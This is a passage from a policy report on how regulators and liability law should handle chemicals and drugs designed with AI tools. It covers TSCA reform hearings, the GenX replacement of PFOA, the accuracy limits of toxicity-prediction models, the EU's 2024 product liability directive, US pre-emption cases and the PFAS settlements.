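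Richard Engler, a former EPA chemist who spoke at the hearing for an industry coalition, said EPA restricts 85 to 90% of new chemicals because it treats any hazard as a risk. A shark is a hazard to swimmers, he said, but a risk only to those near it. Senator Alex Padilla objected that under the proposed test EPA could not act on a chemical with a 45% chance of causing cancer in pregnant women. Engler answered that EPA now wants about 99% certainty that a chemical is safe before leaving it unrestricted. He may be right that EPA sets the bar too high, but new chemicals have no track record, and the proposed test would favour companies that know the least about their products.

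Neither draft has become law. Bergeson's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that Congress postponed the amendments as the midterm elections approached and extended EPA's power to charge fees only until 11 December 2026. According to National Law Review's *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026), published after the elections, the departing Congress might renew the fees but would probably not change the law's key terms.

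It has become harder to correct mistakes after a chemical is on the market. National Law Review's *Recent Federal Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that on 15 September 2026 a federal appeals court struck down EPA's restrictions on the solvent methylene chloride, and that the ruling will probably affect many other chemicals. If it does, the review before production matters more.

### Pesticides, enzymes and engineered microbes

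Pesticides are the main exception to these lenient rules. They are meant to kill and farmers spread them on food, so both the EU and the United States require a full set of safety studies before sale. In the United States, the EPA can ask for more than 100 studies. The EU approves a new active ingredient for ten years at first, and each member state then authorises the products that contain it.

Enzymes usually break down quickly in the environment, but people who inhale them can become allergic. In the 1960s workers in detergent factories developed asthma from enzyme dust, and manufacturers later coated the granules to keep the dust down. Under American food law, a company can use an enzyme in food without FDA approval if qualified experts generally recognise it as safe, and the company can decide for itself whether the enzyme meets that test. Such a decision is hard to justify for a designed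 protein with no natural relative, since experts have no experience of it.

Engineered microbes can multiply, so a small release may grow. EPA must review notices about them within 90 days, as it must for new chemicals. The EU requires consent before anyone releases them into the environment.

### How GenX replaced PFOA

For decades the American company DuPont used PFOA to make the non-stick coating Teflon. PFOA is one of the PFAS, a family of chemicals whose carbon-fluorine bonds hardly ever break down in nature. In 2012 a panel of scientists, drawing on a health survey of about 69,000 people living near a DuPont plant in West Virginia, concluded that PFOA was probably linked to kidney and testicular cancer, among other diseases. Eight companies had already agreed in 2006, at EPA's urging, to work towards eliminating PFOA by 2015.

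DuPont replaced PFOA, which has a chain of eight carbon atoms, with GenX, which has six carbons and an oxygen atom that interrupts the chain. DuPont notified EPA in 2008, and in January 2009 EPA allowed production under an order that recorded its concern that GenX would persist and could be toxic. The order required DuPont to capture or destroy 99% of its process releases and to carry out further tests. A two-year rat study found tumours of the liver, pancreas and testes, but it finished in 2013, when GenX was already in commercial use.

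Detlef Knappe of North Carolina State University and his colleagues then looked for the chemical in the Cape Fear River, downstream of the factory that made it. In *Legacy and Emerging Perfluoroalkyl Substances Are Important Drinking Water Contaminants* (2016) they reported an average of 631 nanograms per litre at the intake of a water plant, where treatment did not remove the chemical. A local newspaper published the story in June 2017. Chemours, which had taken over the factory from DuPont, said that another process on the site had been releasing GenX as a by-product since 1980. The 2009 order did not cover by-products.

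Within weeks, North Carolina set a health goal for GenX of 140 nanograms per litre. In 2019 Chemours agreed to pay the state a $12 million penalty and install equipment to destroy its emissions. That year ECHA placed GenX, which had also been through REACH registration, on its list of substances of very high concern, partly because it moves easily through water. EPA set a drinking water limit of 10 nanograms per litre in 2024, then announced in May 2025 that it planned to withdraw and reconsider the limit.

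GenX leaves the body much faster than PFOA. Researchers who tested the blood of 344 local residents in 2017 and 2018 did not detect it, although they found other fluorinated chemicals from the factory. In 2021 EPA set a safe dose for GenX that was about a seventh of the one it then used for PFOA, but in 2024 it cut the PFOA dose to a hundredth of the GenX dose. On current evidence, GenX is probably the less toxic of the two. Regulators failed by letting a persistent chemical into general use before the cancer study was finished, and by overlooking where most of the pollution came from.

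### Would AI repeat the mistake?

AI could easily speed up the replacement of restricted chemicals with similar, less studied ones, since a generator could propose fifty in an afternoon. If a chemist gives a generator PFOA and asks for a molecule that works as well but isn't on a restricted list, the best-scoring proposals will probably be close relatives of PFOA, because the scoring models are most reliable for molecules like it. In PFAS, the bonds that make a coating durable also make its ingredients persist. Carlos de Prada, a Spanish campaigner, complains in El Español's *Europa aparca su gran reforma de los químicos* (2026) that more than ten years can pass between the first suspicion about a chemical and its restriction, and that a similar but less studied one may then take its place.

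The same tools could search much further from the original molecule and score every proposal for persistence, mobility in water and toxicity as well as performance. Users have to set them up to do this, and they need data to train the scoring models. Persistence is the best property to start with, because a standard test of whether bacteria can break a substance down takes 28 days, while a cancer study in rats takes two years.

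Strict review of new chemicals can also keep worse old ones in use. Senator John Curtis told the hearing that some aircraft must carry a chemical in the cargo hold that is worse for the environment than one EPA has already allowed in the cabin. In a survey by SOCMA (2026), an American trade association that is lobbying for faster reviews, nearly half of respondents said delays were slowing the development of alternatives to PFAS. SOCMA has an interest in that answer, but reviews that take years do protect the products already on sale.

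### The arithmetic of scale

Suppose, for illustration, that one new compound in 100 has a serious hidden hazard, and that a prediction model identifies 90% of the hazardous compounds and correctly clears 90% of the safe ones.

| | 1,000 compounds | 100,000 compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 10 | 1,000 |
| Hazardous and caught | 9 | 900 |
| Hazardous and missed | 1 | 100 |
| Safe but rejected | 99 | 9,900 |
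| Cleared in total | 892 | 89,200 |

The model lowers the chance that a cleared compound is hazardous from one in 100 to one in 892. But the number of missed hazards grows with the number of compounds released, so if companies released about nine times as many as before, the public would face as many missed hazards as it did without the model.

Companies won't release 100,000 new chemicals soon. EPA received 40,151 pre-manufacture notices between 1979 and June 2016 (*New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*) and now receives about 500 notices and other applications a year (*Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*). If releases stayed at 500 a year, better screening would reduce harm. The danger is that companies will use cheap design to release more chemicals.

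The model flags 108 of the first 1,000 compounds for rejection, but only nine of those, about 8%, are hazardous. Under the Senate's proposed standard, EPA could not restrict a compound just because the model had flagged it, since an 8% chance of being hazardous falls far short of more likely than not. Freedhoff warned that EPA might not even be able to require the tests that would show whether a flagged compound is hazardous. A model like this one can help regulators choose which compounds to test, but a flag alone should not be grounds for a ban.

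### How accurate the models are on unfamiliar chemicals

A 90% catch rate is optimistic for new chemicals. Luechtefeld, Marsh and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Learning of Toxicological Big Data*, reported balanced accuracy of 80 to 95% across nine health hazards. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hazardous chemicals caught and the share of safe ones cleared. They tested their model on a held-out part of a large data set, so many of the test chemicals probably closely resembled ones it had learned from. They also found that repeating an animal test gave the same answer only 78 to 96% of the time, so the tests are an imperfect standard.

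Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences had Ames test results, which show whether a chemical mutates bacteria, for 12,140 new chemicals that no model developer had used. Twelve suppliers tested 17 prediction tools on these chemicals. Honma and colleagues (2019) report in *Improvement of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Tools* that most of the tools identified more than half of the mutagens, and that overall accuracy reached 80% at best. Only about one chemical in seven was a mutagen, so a tool that labelled every chemical non-mutagenic would have been about 85% accurate. A second round, held from 2020 to 2022 with 21 teams, produced no better results overall.

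If a model catches 60% of hazards instead of 90%, it misses four in the first 1,000 compounds and 400 in 100,000. Releases would then need to grow only a little more than twofold to cancel the benefit of screening.

The Ames test is also an easy case, because it is cheap and thousands of results exist. Far fewer chemicals have results for cancer, hormone disruption or harm to unborn children, the latent harms that matter most here. In *General purpose models for the chemical sciences*, Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2025) note that the largest data set in one chemistry collection is about three million times the size of the smallest, and that every prediction still needs experimental proof. They expect general models such as large language models to make better use of the small data sets. They may be right, but a developer who claims this for a model should have to show it on chemicals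 with unpublished results.

### Five ways to keep up

A regulator can assess chemicals by class, presuming that every member of a family shares the worst known hazard until a company shows otherwise. This directly addresses the replacement of a restricted chemical with a similar, hazardous one. The EU's 2024 ban on bisphenol A in food packaging also covers other hazardous bisphenols, including bisphenol S, which had replaced it in many till receipts and affects some of the same hormones. In 2023, five European countries proposed restricting more than 10,000 PFAS as a group. EU environment commissioner Jessika Roswall wants to adopt PFAS restrictions by the end of 2026, according to Table.Briefings' *REACH* (2026).

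Assessing by class also catches combined exposure. If ten similar compounds are each present at a fifth of the safe level, and their effects add up, people receive twice the safe dose although every compound passes on its own. A class can include harmless members, some of which have no substitute, but companies can show this with data and are best able to bear that burden. Regulators also need to know which compounds are in use. A US rule requiring companies to report the PFAS they made or imported from 2011 to 2022 may take effect as late as 31 January 2027, and National Law Review's *What Is Happening with EPA’s TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule?* (2026) predicts that EPA will narrow it first.

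Requiring test data before sale would stop companies from benefiting by not testing. Engler says missing data is not the main cause of delay at EPA, but EPA may still lack the data to judge latent harms. Cost is a stronger objection to the requirement. If one set of tests costs $100,000, testing all 892 cleared compounds would cost $89 million to find a single hazard. That would be worth paying if the hazard were another PFOA, but not if it were a mild irritant. Testing should therefore start with persistence, and only compounds that persist or build up in the body should need the expensive studies early.

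Tonnage thresholds would need to change as well. A company that used AI to design 100 similar compounds and sold 0.9 tonnes of each would put 90 tonnes on the European market without registering anything. Adding up tonnage across a family of similar compounds would close that gap. In the United States, more than half of applications ask for an exemption, such as one for low volumes, though EPA no longer exempts new PFAS in this way.

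A cap on approvals would limit the number of missed hazards, which no accuracy target can do. But it would also shut out safe replacements, and compounds already wait in a queue for review. EPA could review compounds that replace a known hazard first, as long as they still had to provide the same evidence, because hazardous replacements such as GenX would also have qualified for priority.

Fees can pay for independent tests and reviewers. TSCA fees cover about 25% of the cost of reviewing new chemicals, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse said at the hearing, and EPA needs the help. Freedhoff said a quarter of its staff had left in a year, along with a third of the lawyers who worked on chemical safety. A $200,000 charge on each of 500 notices a year would give EPA $100 million a year to commission tests itself, so companies would not choose the laboratories. A flat charge would be hard on small firms,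 so it could rise with the number of similar compounds a company submits. A fee that Congress must keep renewing is an unreliable source of funding, as the extension to 11 December shows.

The last option is to design substances that break down safely. In December 2022 the European Commission recommended a voluntary framework called safe and sustainable by design. Designers first assess a substance's hazards, then the risks to people who make it, then the risks to users and the environment, and finally its effects over its life cycle, from raw materials to waste. The framework is especially useful for AI design because adding a constraint takes almost no effort before anyone has made the molecule.

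A design team could apply the framework by rejecting any structure that a model predicts will persist, before scoring performance. Some products have to last, so their molecules should break down only after use, which is harder to design. The team should also check the breakdown products. The car refrigerant HFO-1234yf replaced a strong greenhouse gas and lasts only about two weeks in the air, but it turns into trifluoroacetic acid, a very persistent PFAS. The framework is voluntary and companies lose nothing by ignoring it, so funders should make it a condition of their grants.

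### Who is exposed

Workers are exposed to a new chemical first and at the highest doses. American lawmakers disagree about whether EPA should assume that employers protect them. A House discussion draft would tell EPA not to assume that employers break workplace safety rules, according to JD Supra's *House Releases Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize TSCA*. Industry considers this obvious because the rules are binding. But assuming full compliance leaves out the workers who need protection most, those whose employers do not comply.

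Chip makers have a better case for lighter review. David Isaacs of the Semiconductor Industry Association told the Senate that chip factories use tiny amounts of new chemicals in closed, automated systems. The Senate draft would let EPA approve a chemical for one such use, under a plan binding everyone who handles it. Another company could not use the chemical differently without a new review. Freedhoff liked the idea but thought EPA would struggle to run it. The plan would also have to cover wastewater and by-products, since GenX reached the river that way.

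Neighbours are usually the last to learn of a chemical and may have to pay to remove it. The water utility in Wilmington, on the Cape Fear River, spent about $43 million on filters and has sued to recover its costs. Knappe's team needed specialised equipment to find GenX because nobody was routinely looking for it. Neighbours could find out sooner if companies had to give regulators a pure sample of each new compound and a method for detecting it in water.

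People in countries with weak regulation are exposed to chemicals that richer countries have rejected. In 2018, European companies gave notice of plans to export more than 81,000 tonnes of pesticides that the EU had banned from its own fields, according to the campaign groups Public Eye and Unearthed. The exporters reply that pests differ between climates and that each government can decide for itself. That principle is fair, but a government needs toxicologists and inspectors to make the decision. Under the Rotterdam Convention, exporters need the importing country's consent only for hazardous chemicals on an agreed list. A newly designed compound would not be on it, so officials in the importing country might know only what the seller told them.

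## Deciding who pays when a released compound does harm

Some released compounds will injure people however carefully regulators work, because trials miss rare harms and pollution can go unnoticed for years. Without liability rules, the injured people would bear the cost themselves. These rules shift some of that cost to others, and because companies know the rules in advance, they also affect how much testing companies choose to pay for.

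### Seven possible payers

The best party to hold liable is one that could have reduced the risk, knew about it or could have found out, and has the money to pay.

| | Control over the risk | Knowledge of it | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Some, through training data and warnings about the model's limits | Knows how the model performs, but rarely what users make with it | From a university group to Alphabet |
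| Company that chose the molecule | The most | The most | Often little, if it is a start-up |
| Manufacturer | Over purity, worker safety and emissions | Good on the process, less so on the molecule | Usually good |
| Seller | Over warnings and who can buy | Good once complaints arrive | Good for a drug company, poor for a pharmacy |
| Insurer | Indirect, through prices and conditions | What the customer discloses | Good, up to the policy limit |
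| State | Through testing rules and authorisation | What companies submit | The best |
| Injured person | Almost none | The least | Usually the worst |

The company that chose the molecule should normally pay first, since it decided which tests to run and saw the results. A large drug company that also makes and sells the drug can usually afford to, so few of the other possible payers matter. They matter when a start-up designs the molecule, a contract factory makes it and a third company sells it. It is better for insurers and the state to pay only when the company has no money.

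### What an injured person has to prove

Under fault liability, also called negligence, the injured person must prove that the company was careless. This is hard because the company holds nearly all the evidence about what it did. Strict liability removes that burden, but the injured person must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, so a company does not pay for every side effect.

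A product can be defective because a batch came out wrong, because its design is unsafe or because the company failed to warn about a danger. Most American lawsuits over drugs concern warnings. The company must tell doctors about serious risks, including those it discovers after the launch.

Design claims against drugs are much harder to win. An engineer can fit a car with a better brake, but changing a molecule produces a different drug that needs its own trials. Under one influential American standard, a drug's design is defective only if no well-informed doctor would prescribe the drug to any group of patients. Many states also expect the injured person to identify a safer design that the company could have used.

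AI could make it easier to name an alternative design, because an expert witness can ask a generator for fifty of them. Those suggestions alone should not persuade a court, since nobody has tested them. The company's own records could be more damaging. If its ranking model predicted the same benefit and much lower toxicity for another molecule, a jury would want to know why the team passed it over.

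### When federal approval blocks a claim in the United States

Drug companies have often argued that FDA approval should protect them from lawsuits under state law. They rely on the doctrine of pre-emption, under which federal law overrides conflicting state rules. The US Supreme Court has accepted the argument for some drugs and rejected it for others.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled six to three that FDA approval of a drug's label did not protect the manufacturer from a state claim for inadequate warning. Diana Levine lost her forearm to gangrene after a Vermont clinic injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan directly into a vein and some of it reached an artery. The label warned of this danger but did not forbid the method. Wyeth argued that it could not comply with both the FDA and a state duty to give a stronger warning. The court disagreed because FDA rules let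 a company strengthen a warning at once and seek approval afterwards. Wyeth's defence would have succeeded only with clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning. In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), the court added that a judge, not a jury, decides whether that evidence exists.

A company that sells a generic, a cheap copy of an older drug, must use the same label as the original. The US Supreme Court held in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) that such a company therefore cannot be sued for failing to strengthen the warning.

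Karen Bartlett tried to get round that ruling. She took a painkiller, sulindac, for a sore shoulder, and her pharmacist supplied a generic version made by Mutual Pharmaceutical. A rare reaction destroyed about two-thirds of her skin and left her nearly blind, and a jury awarded her $21 million because it found the drug's design unsafe. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), the Supreme Court overturned the award by five votes to four. Mutual could change neither the molecule nor the label, so it could not have met New Hampshire's standard. A lower court had reasoned that Mutual could have stopped selling sulindac. The majority rejected this argument because a company can always stop selling, so accepting it would leave pre-emption with almost no effect.

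A new AI-designed drug will start out, like Phenergan, as a brand-name product whose maker can change the label, so patients will be able to sue over missing warnings. But about nine in ten American prescriptions are for generics, so if a harm is discovered twenty years after launch, most people then taking the drug will have no claim against the company that made their pills.

Claims that a company should have chosen a different molecule may fail even against a brand-name drug maker. In *Yates v. Ortho-McNeil-Janssen* (2015), a case about a contraceptive patch, a federal appeals court held that the maker could not change an approved drug without the FDA's permission. The court also declined to guess whether the FDA would have approved a different version in the first place. Some trial courts disagree, but courts that follow *Yates* will not hear an expert who proposes fifty alternative molecules.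 Industrial chemicals are different, because the Toxic Substances Control Act preserves most lawsuits under state law.

### The EU's new directive

The EU has had strict liability for defective products since 1985. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces that law for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, a date that a correction moved a day earlier, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The 1985 rules still govern products placed on the market before then, so the two systems will run side by side for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

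A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A company cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect on the leaflet. Authorisation alone is not a defence either. The company has a defence only if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect.

The directive helps patients most with evidence. If a woman's liver failed two years after she started taking an AI-designed drug, she would proceed roughly as follows.

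1. She presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as her medical records and a few similar reports.
2. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, including summaries that it has to prepare for the purpose. Judges must limit this to what is necessary and can protect trade secrets.
3. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the drug is defective. It does the same if she shows that the drug broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
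4. If the company complies but the science makes her case excessively difficult to prove, she only has to show that a defect is likely, or that a causal link is. The court then presumes it.
5. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

The preamble lists machine learning as an example of a complex technology, and the link between a drug and a later illness as an example of a complex causal link. An AI-designed drug could involve both.

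A claimant has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. The longer limit matters because the EU's Court of Justice, in a recent case against Sanofi Pasteur, upheld the old ten-year limit even for people whose illness was still getting worse.

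Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damage to property that they do not use solely for work, and lost personal data. A water company that has to install filters therefore cannot use it. The directive also concerns products, so it probably would not help people who drank a by-product that a factory discharged into a river, as happened with GenX. They would need to use environmental law or bring a negligence claim.

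### Where the directive is in force

The 27 member states had to write the directive into national law by 9 December, and many missed the deadline. In late summer Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany finished on 27 October (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026). On 4 December Ireland had not published a draft (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Januschewsky, an Austrian communications consultant, reported that his government had not yet sent a bill to parliament (*Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). At least four states have finished, and a few more, such as Slovakia and the Netherlands, may have done so during the autumn.

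If a state is late in putting the directive into national law, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. Courts must still interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. The person might also sue the government for the delay, but that would take a second lawsuit.

National versions of the directive also differ. Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold than "excessive" difficulty, which may conflict with the directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules. Germany's law lets courts order people outside the lawsuit, including software suppliers, to disclose evidence.

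But the German law doesn't cover medicines. Germany adopted special rules for them after the sedative thalidomide harmed thousands of unborn children, and the directive lets it keep those rules. Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) compares the two systems. Under the medicines law, a patient needs to show only that the drug was capable of causing the injury, and can demand information from regulators as well as the company. Drug companies must carry insurance. But the law covers only death and substantial injury, and it caps what a company pays at €600,000 per person and €120 million per drug. Two hundred maximum claims would reach the €120 million cap, and a harm that affects one user in 5,000 would injure 200 people among a million users.

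Britain is outside the EU and still uses rules based on the 1985 directive. In October 2026 its Law Commission proposed treating software and AI systems as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), and the Commission expects to report in late 2027. Northern Ireland must adopt the EU's version, but by September it had made no significant progress, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026).

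### Is a design model a component?

Under the directive, the maker of a defective component is liable along with the maker of the finished product. A component can be intangible, but it must be "integrated into, or inter-connected with, a product". Software that controls an insulin pump clearly qualifies, but a model that proposed the molecule in a pill almost certainly does not, because the pill contains the molecule, not the model, and would work the same way if someone deleted the model. No court has yet ruled on this.

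A patient could argue instead that the model itself is a defective product. The directive treats software as a product even when customers use it over the internet, and treats AI providers as manufacturers. But it does not treat information as a product, and a proposed structure looks a lot like information. The patient would also have to show that the software was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, which is difficult when users discard nearly everything it proposes. If a court did find the software defective, however, the developer could not reduce its liability by blaming the drug company's poor testing, so developers face a small chance of having to pay very large damages.

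An AI company that designs a drug and also sells it is the manufacturer. If it licenses the molecule to someone else before launch, it can defend itself by proving that it never put the drug on the market. A university that releases a free, open-source tool such as RFdiffusion3 is exempt as long as it does so outside any commercial activity.

It is less clear how the directive treats designed genes. It also counts a "digital manufacturing file" as a product, meaning a template that lets a machine make a physical object automatically. The lawmakers had 3D printing in mind, but a sequence file that runs a benchtop DNA synthesizer seems to fit the definition. A company that sells such files could be strictly liable for them, whereas one that sells a drawing of a small molecule probably would not be, because a chemist still has to work out how to make the molecule.

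### Should model developers pay anyway?

People who want developers to pay argue that otherwise the injured may get nothing. In the 1980s the American company Vitek sold jaw implants coated with Teflon, which broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt, and hundreds of patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won almost every case but spent tens of millions of dollars on lawyers, and some material suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. In 1998 Congress responded with a law that lets most such suppliers get these lawsuits dismissed quickly.

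The suppliers' argument applies well to a developer that charges a modest fee and never learns which molecule a customer pursued. Under strict liability, it would have to raise its price to cover harm from thousands of projects it cannot see, or withdraw the tool. But a developer that knew its toxicity model failed on a certain class of compounds and kept quiet should pay for the harm its silence caused, because it controlled the information. Fault is therefore the better standard for developers, and strict liability for whoever chose the molecule. This would not have helped Vitek's patients, because the liable company had no money.

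### How contracts move the loss

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. It can move the cost of an injury from one company to another, but under the directive a contract cannot reduce what the companies owe the injured person. If two companies are liable for the same harm, the injured person can collect the full amount from either, and the companies then divide the cost between themselves.

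A guide from LES USA & Canada, an association of licensing professionals, covers deals in which an AI company licenses molecules and its design platform to a drug company. The drug company will typically ask for indemnities against claims that the AI company trained its platform on data it had no right to use, and may seek protection from cyberattacks and technical failure. Both sides will negotiate hard over patent infringement. The guide does not discuss injuries to patients. In most drug licences, the company that runs the trials and sells the drug takes on that risk, and it usually should.

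Moving the risk back to the AI company would often achieve little. If a drug causes $300 million of harm and the start-up that promised to cover it has only $50 million, the drug company still pays at least $250 million. The drug company would do better to require the start-up to hand over every toxicity prediction and failed assay for the molecule, and to accept liability for anything it withheld. The drug company could then act on the information before a trial. The directive similarly lets a small software maker that supplies a component agree in advance with its customer that the customer will not pass a loss back to it. The customer remains fully liable to the injured person.

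Governments also take on losses by contract. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many agreed to indemnify vaccine makers, who would otherwise have delayed sales or charged more. An indemnity can be worth giving to get vaccines sooner, but taxpayers then carry a risk that only the company can reduce. Indemnities should exclude harm that the company knew about and hid.

### Harm that nobody could have foreseen

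Under the directive, a company can avoid liability through the development-risk defence, also called the state-of-the-art defence, by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not what the company itself knew. In a 1997 case about the old directive, an adviser to the EU's top court suggested that a European manufacturer could not be expected to know of research that a scientist in Manchuria published only in Chinese in a local journal.

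Courts have disagreed about whether producers are liable for risks that scientists know of but cannot detect. In 1999 a Dutch court accepted the defence for blood infected with HIV, because no test could have found the virus in that donation. In 2001 an English judge rejected it for blood infected with hepatitis C, because doctors already knew that some blood carried the infection, even though no screening test had existed for much of the period. A patient injured by an AI-designed chemical could use the English judge's reasoning. If a company knows that its toxicity model misses four in ten hazards, it knows that some of the compounds it clears are dangerous, even if it can't tell which.

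Supporters of keeping the defence argue that liability cannot make companies avoid a danger nobody can discover, so it only makes new products more expensive. Insurers also struggle to price a risk with no history. Supporters of full strict liability reply that the choice is about who bears an unavoidable loss. A company can spread the cost across all its buyers through the price, while an injured person bears all of it. A company that must pay for unknown harms also has a reason to look for them, so whether a danger could have been discovered depends partly on how hard companies searched.

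The last argument is the strongest, and AI strengthens it. A company can now run a new molecule through dozens of toxicity models for almost nothing, so it will be harder to claim that a hazard was undiscoverable. This argument could be taken too far, because with enough models, nearly every molecule will be flagged by at least one, and an injured person's lawyer will find that model afterwards. Courts could ask whether the flag would have justified a test at the time, given how often the model was wrong.

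The directive lets member states remove the defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland will keep excluding it for all products, and Hungary limits it for medicines that patients take as instructed. Germany has long made drug companies pay for unforeseeable harm and still has one of Europe's largest drug industries. This is modest evidence that removing the defence doesn't ruin an industry, since Germany also caps liability, which keeps the risk small enough to insure. For medicines and persistent chemicals, whose risks people often cannot assess for themselves, the balance favours removing the defence, capping total liability and using a public fund to cover harm above the cap.

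### A firm too small to pay

Strict liability works only if the liable company has enough to lose. Suppose a firm worth $50 million wants to sell a new coating chemical that has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. A $2 million test would halve that risk, cutting the expected harm from $10 million to $5 million, so the firm ought to run it. But the firm can lose at most $50 million, so the test would reduce its own expected loss by only $250,000, and liability alone gives it too little reason to run the test.

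But the firm cannot lose more than the $50 million it has. Its expected loss is $0.5 million without the test and $0.25 million with it. It would be spending $2 million to save $0.25 million, so it skips the test, even though the law makes it liable for every dollar of harm. The test is worth the firm's while only if it has enough money at stake:

money at stake ≥ cost of the test ÷ reduction in risk = $2 million ÷ 0.005 = $400 million

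| Arrangement | Money at stake | What the test saves | Is a $2 million test worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm alone | $50 million | $0.25 million | No |
| The firm posts a $50 million bond | $50 million | $0.25 million | No |
| $100 million of compulsory insurance | $150 million | $0.75 million | No |
| $350 million of compulsory insurance | $400 million | $2 million | Breaks even |
| Insurance for the full $1 billion | $1 billion | $5 million | Yes |
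| A parent company worth over $1 billion is liable | $1 billion | $5 million | Yes |

Insurance changes the firm's decision if the insurer knows about the test and lowers the premium to match the risk. Full cover would then cost about $5 million with the test and $10 million without it, before the insurer's costs and profit. If the insurer charges every chemical firm the same, the test saves the firm nothing. A low legal minimum for insurance also does little for safety, although injured people would receive more. Germany's €120 million cap on drug claims, which also determines how much cover companies must have, would leave this firm well below the break-even point.

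Insurers may refuse to cover a molecule unlike anything they have seen, which would let them block new chemistry. American nuclear law has a partial solution. Each reactor owner buys as much private insurance as the market will sell, and after a serious accident all the owners must contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total coverage to around $16 billion. Makers of persistent chemicals could share liability in the same way, which would give them a reason to complain about careless rivals.

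A bond is money that the firm deposits, or that a bank guarantees, until the danger has passed. In the example, a bond doesn't change the sum at stake, but it matters for latent harm. If the harm would take 20 years to appear, the owners might expect to have withdrawn the $50 million by then, leaving them with nothing at stake. The bond keeps the money available to compensate injured people. American mining companies already post bonds to pay for restoring the land.

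Parent companies are normally not liable for their subsidiaries' debts. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court confirmed that this applies to pollution, except where the parent ran the polluting plant itself or misused the corporate structure. Making parents liable would stop a large group from avoiding liability by putting its riskiest chemicals into a subsidiary with no money. Critics argue that groups would buy from independent start-ups instead, which is likely, so parent liability would need to be combined with compulsory insurance.

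The directive requires neither. It lets states use funds to compensate injured people when the liable party is insolvent, preferably without public money. A&O Shearman reports that the German parliament has asked the government, in a non-binding request, to consider a privately financed fund of this kind and compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers.

### What the PFAS settlements paid for

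PFAS such as PFOA give the clearest evidence on latent harm. DuPont began using PFOA in West Virginia in the 1950s, and by the 1980s it knew the chemical was in local drinking water. No regulator had made the company disclose this. Neighbours learned of it only after a farmer whose cattle were dying sued in 1999 and a court ordered DuPont to give his lawyer its internal papers.

DuPont's 2005 settlement with residents paid for a panel of scientists, which later linked PFOA to six diseases. DuPont agreed not to dispute that PFOA could cause any illness the panel linked to it, and residents gave up the right to sue over other illnesses. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours paid $671 million to about 3,550 people, an average of roughly $189,000 each before legal fees. The settlement resolved the hardest question, whether PFOA could cause these diseases, once for all claimants. But the process took 12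 years, and some claimants died before it ended.

The largest sums have gone to American water suppliers.

| Company | Settlement with public water systems |
|---|---|
| 3M | $10.3 billion, paid over about 13 years |
| DuPont, Chemours and Corteva | $1.185 billion |
| Tyco | $750 million |
| BASF | $316.5 million |

The settlements total about $12.6 billion. The EPA estimated in 2024 that meeting its new limits on PFAS in drinking water would cost $1.5 billion a year, and the water industry estimated more than twice that for just two of the chemicals. The money therefore covers about three to eight years of treatment, after which customers will pay through their water bills. The settlements left out owners of private wells, and people with cancer had to bring their own claims.

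Corporate changes made it harder to collect, and claimants did far better when they could pursue a large, solvent parent company. DuPont moved its fluorochemicals into Chemours in 2015, and Chemours later sued, alleging that DuPont had badly understated the liabilities it was transferring. In 2021 they agreed with Corteva, another successor company, to share up to $4 billion of costs. Kidde-Fenwal, which sold firefighting foam containing PFAS, filed for bankruptcy in 2023. Claimants then pursued its parent, Carrier, which agreed to pay more than $500 million. In Italy, the factory owner Miteni went bankrupt in 2018 after polluting the water of some 350,000 people.

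Insurers have responded by excluding PFAS from many general policies. This is rational, but it removes cover just as the risk becomes clear. A firm that now uses AI to design a persistent chemical would probably find the same exclusion in its policy, which is another reason for a shared pool.

### Funds that pay without a lawsuit

Under no-fault compensation, a fund pays injured people without requiring proof that anyone was careless. This suits cases in which someone was hurt even though everyone did their job.

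Volunteers in drug trials have the strongest claim to compensation, because they take the risk for other people's benefit. In March 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody that activated the immune system in a new way. All six suffered organ failure within hours, although animal tests had shown no sign of this. They survived, but one lost fingers and toes. The drug's developer, a small German company, TeGenero, had £2 million of insurance and was insolvent within four months. An AI start-up testing a molecule against a target that no drug has acted on could end up in the same position.

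EU law requires every member state to have a system for compensating trial volunteers, and German sponsors must buy insurance that pays at least €500,000 if a volunteer dies or is permanently disabled. American federal rules don't require compensation. For trials with more than minimal risk, the consent form only has to tell volunteers whether they would be compensated. Companies often pay for immediate medical care, but less often for lost wages. The United States could adopt the European rule at little cost, since serious injuries in early trials are rare.

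| Fund | Who finances it | What the injured person shows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
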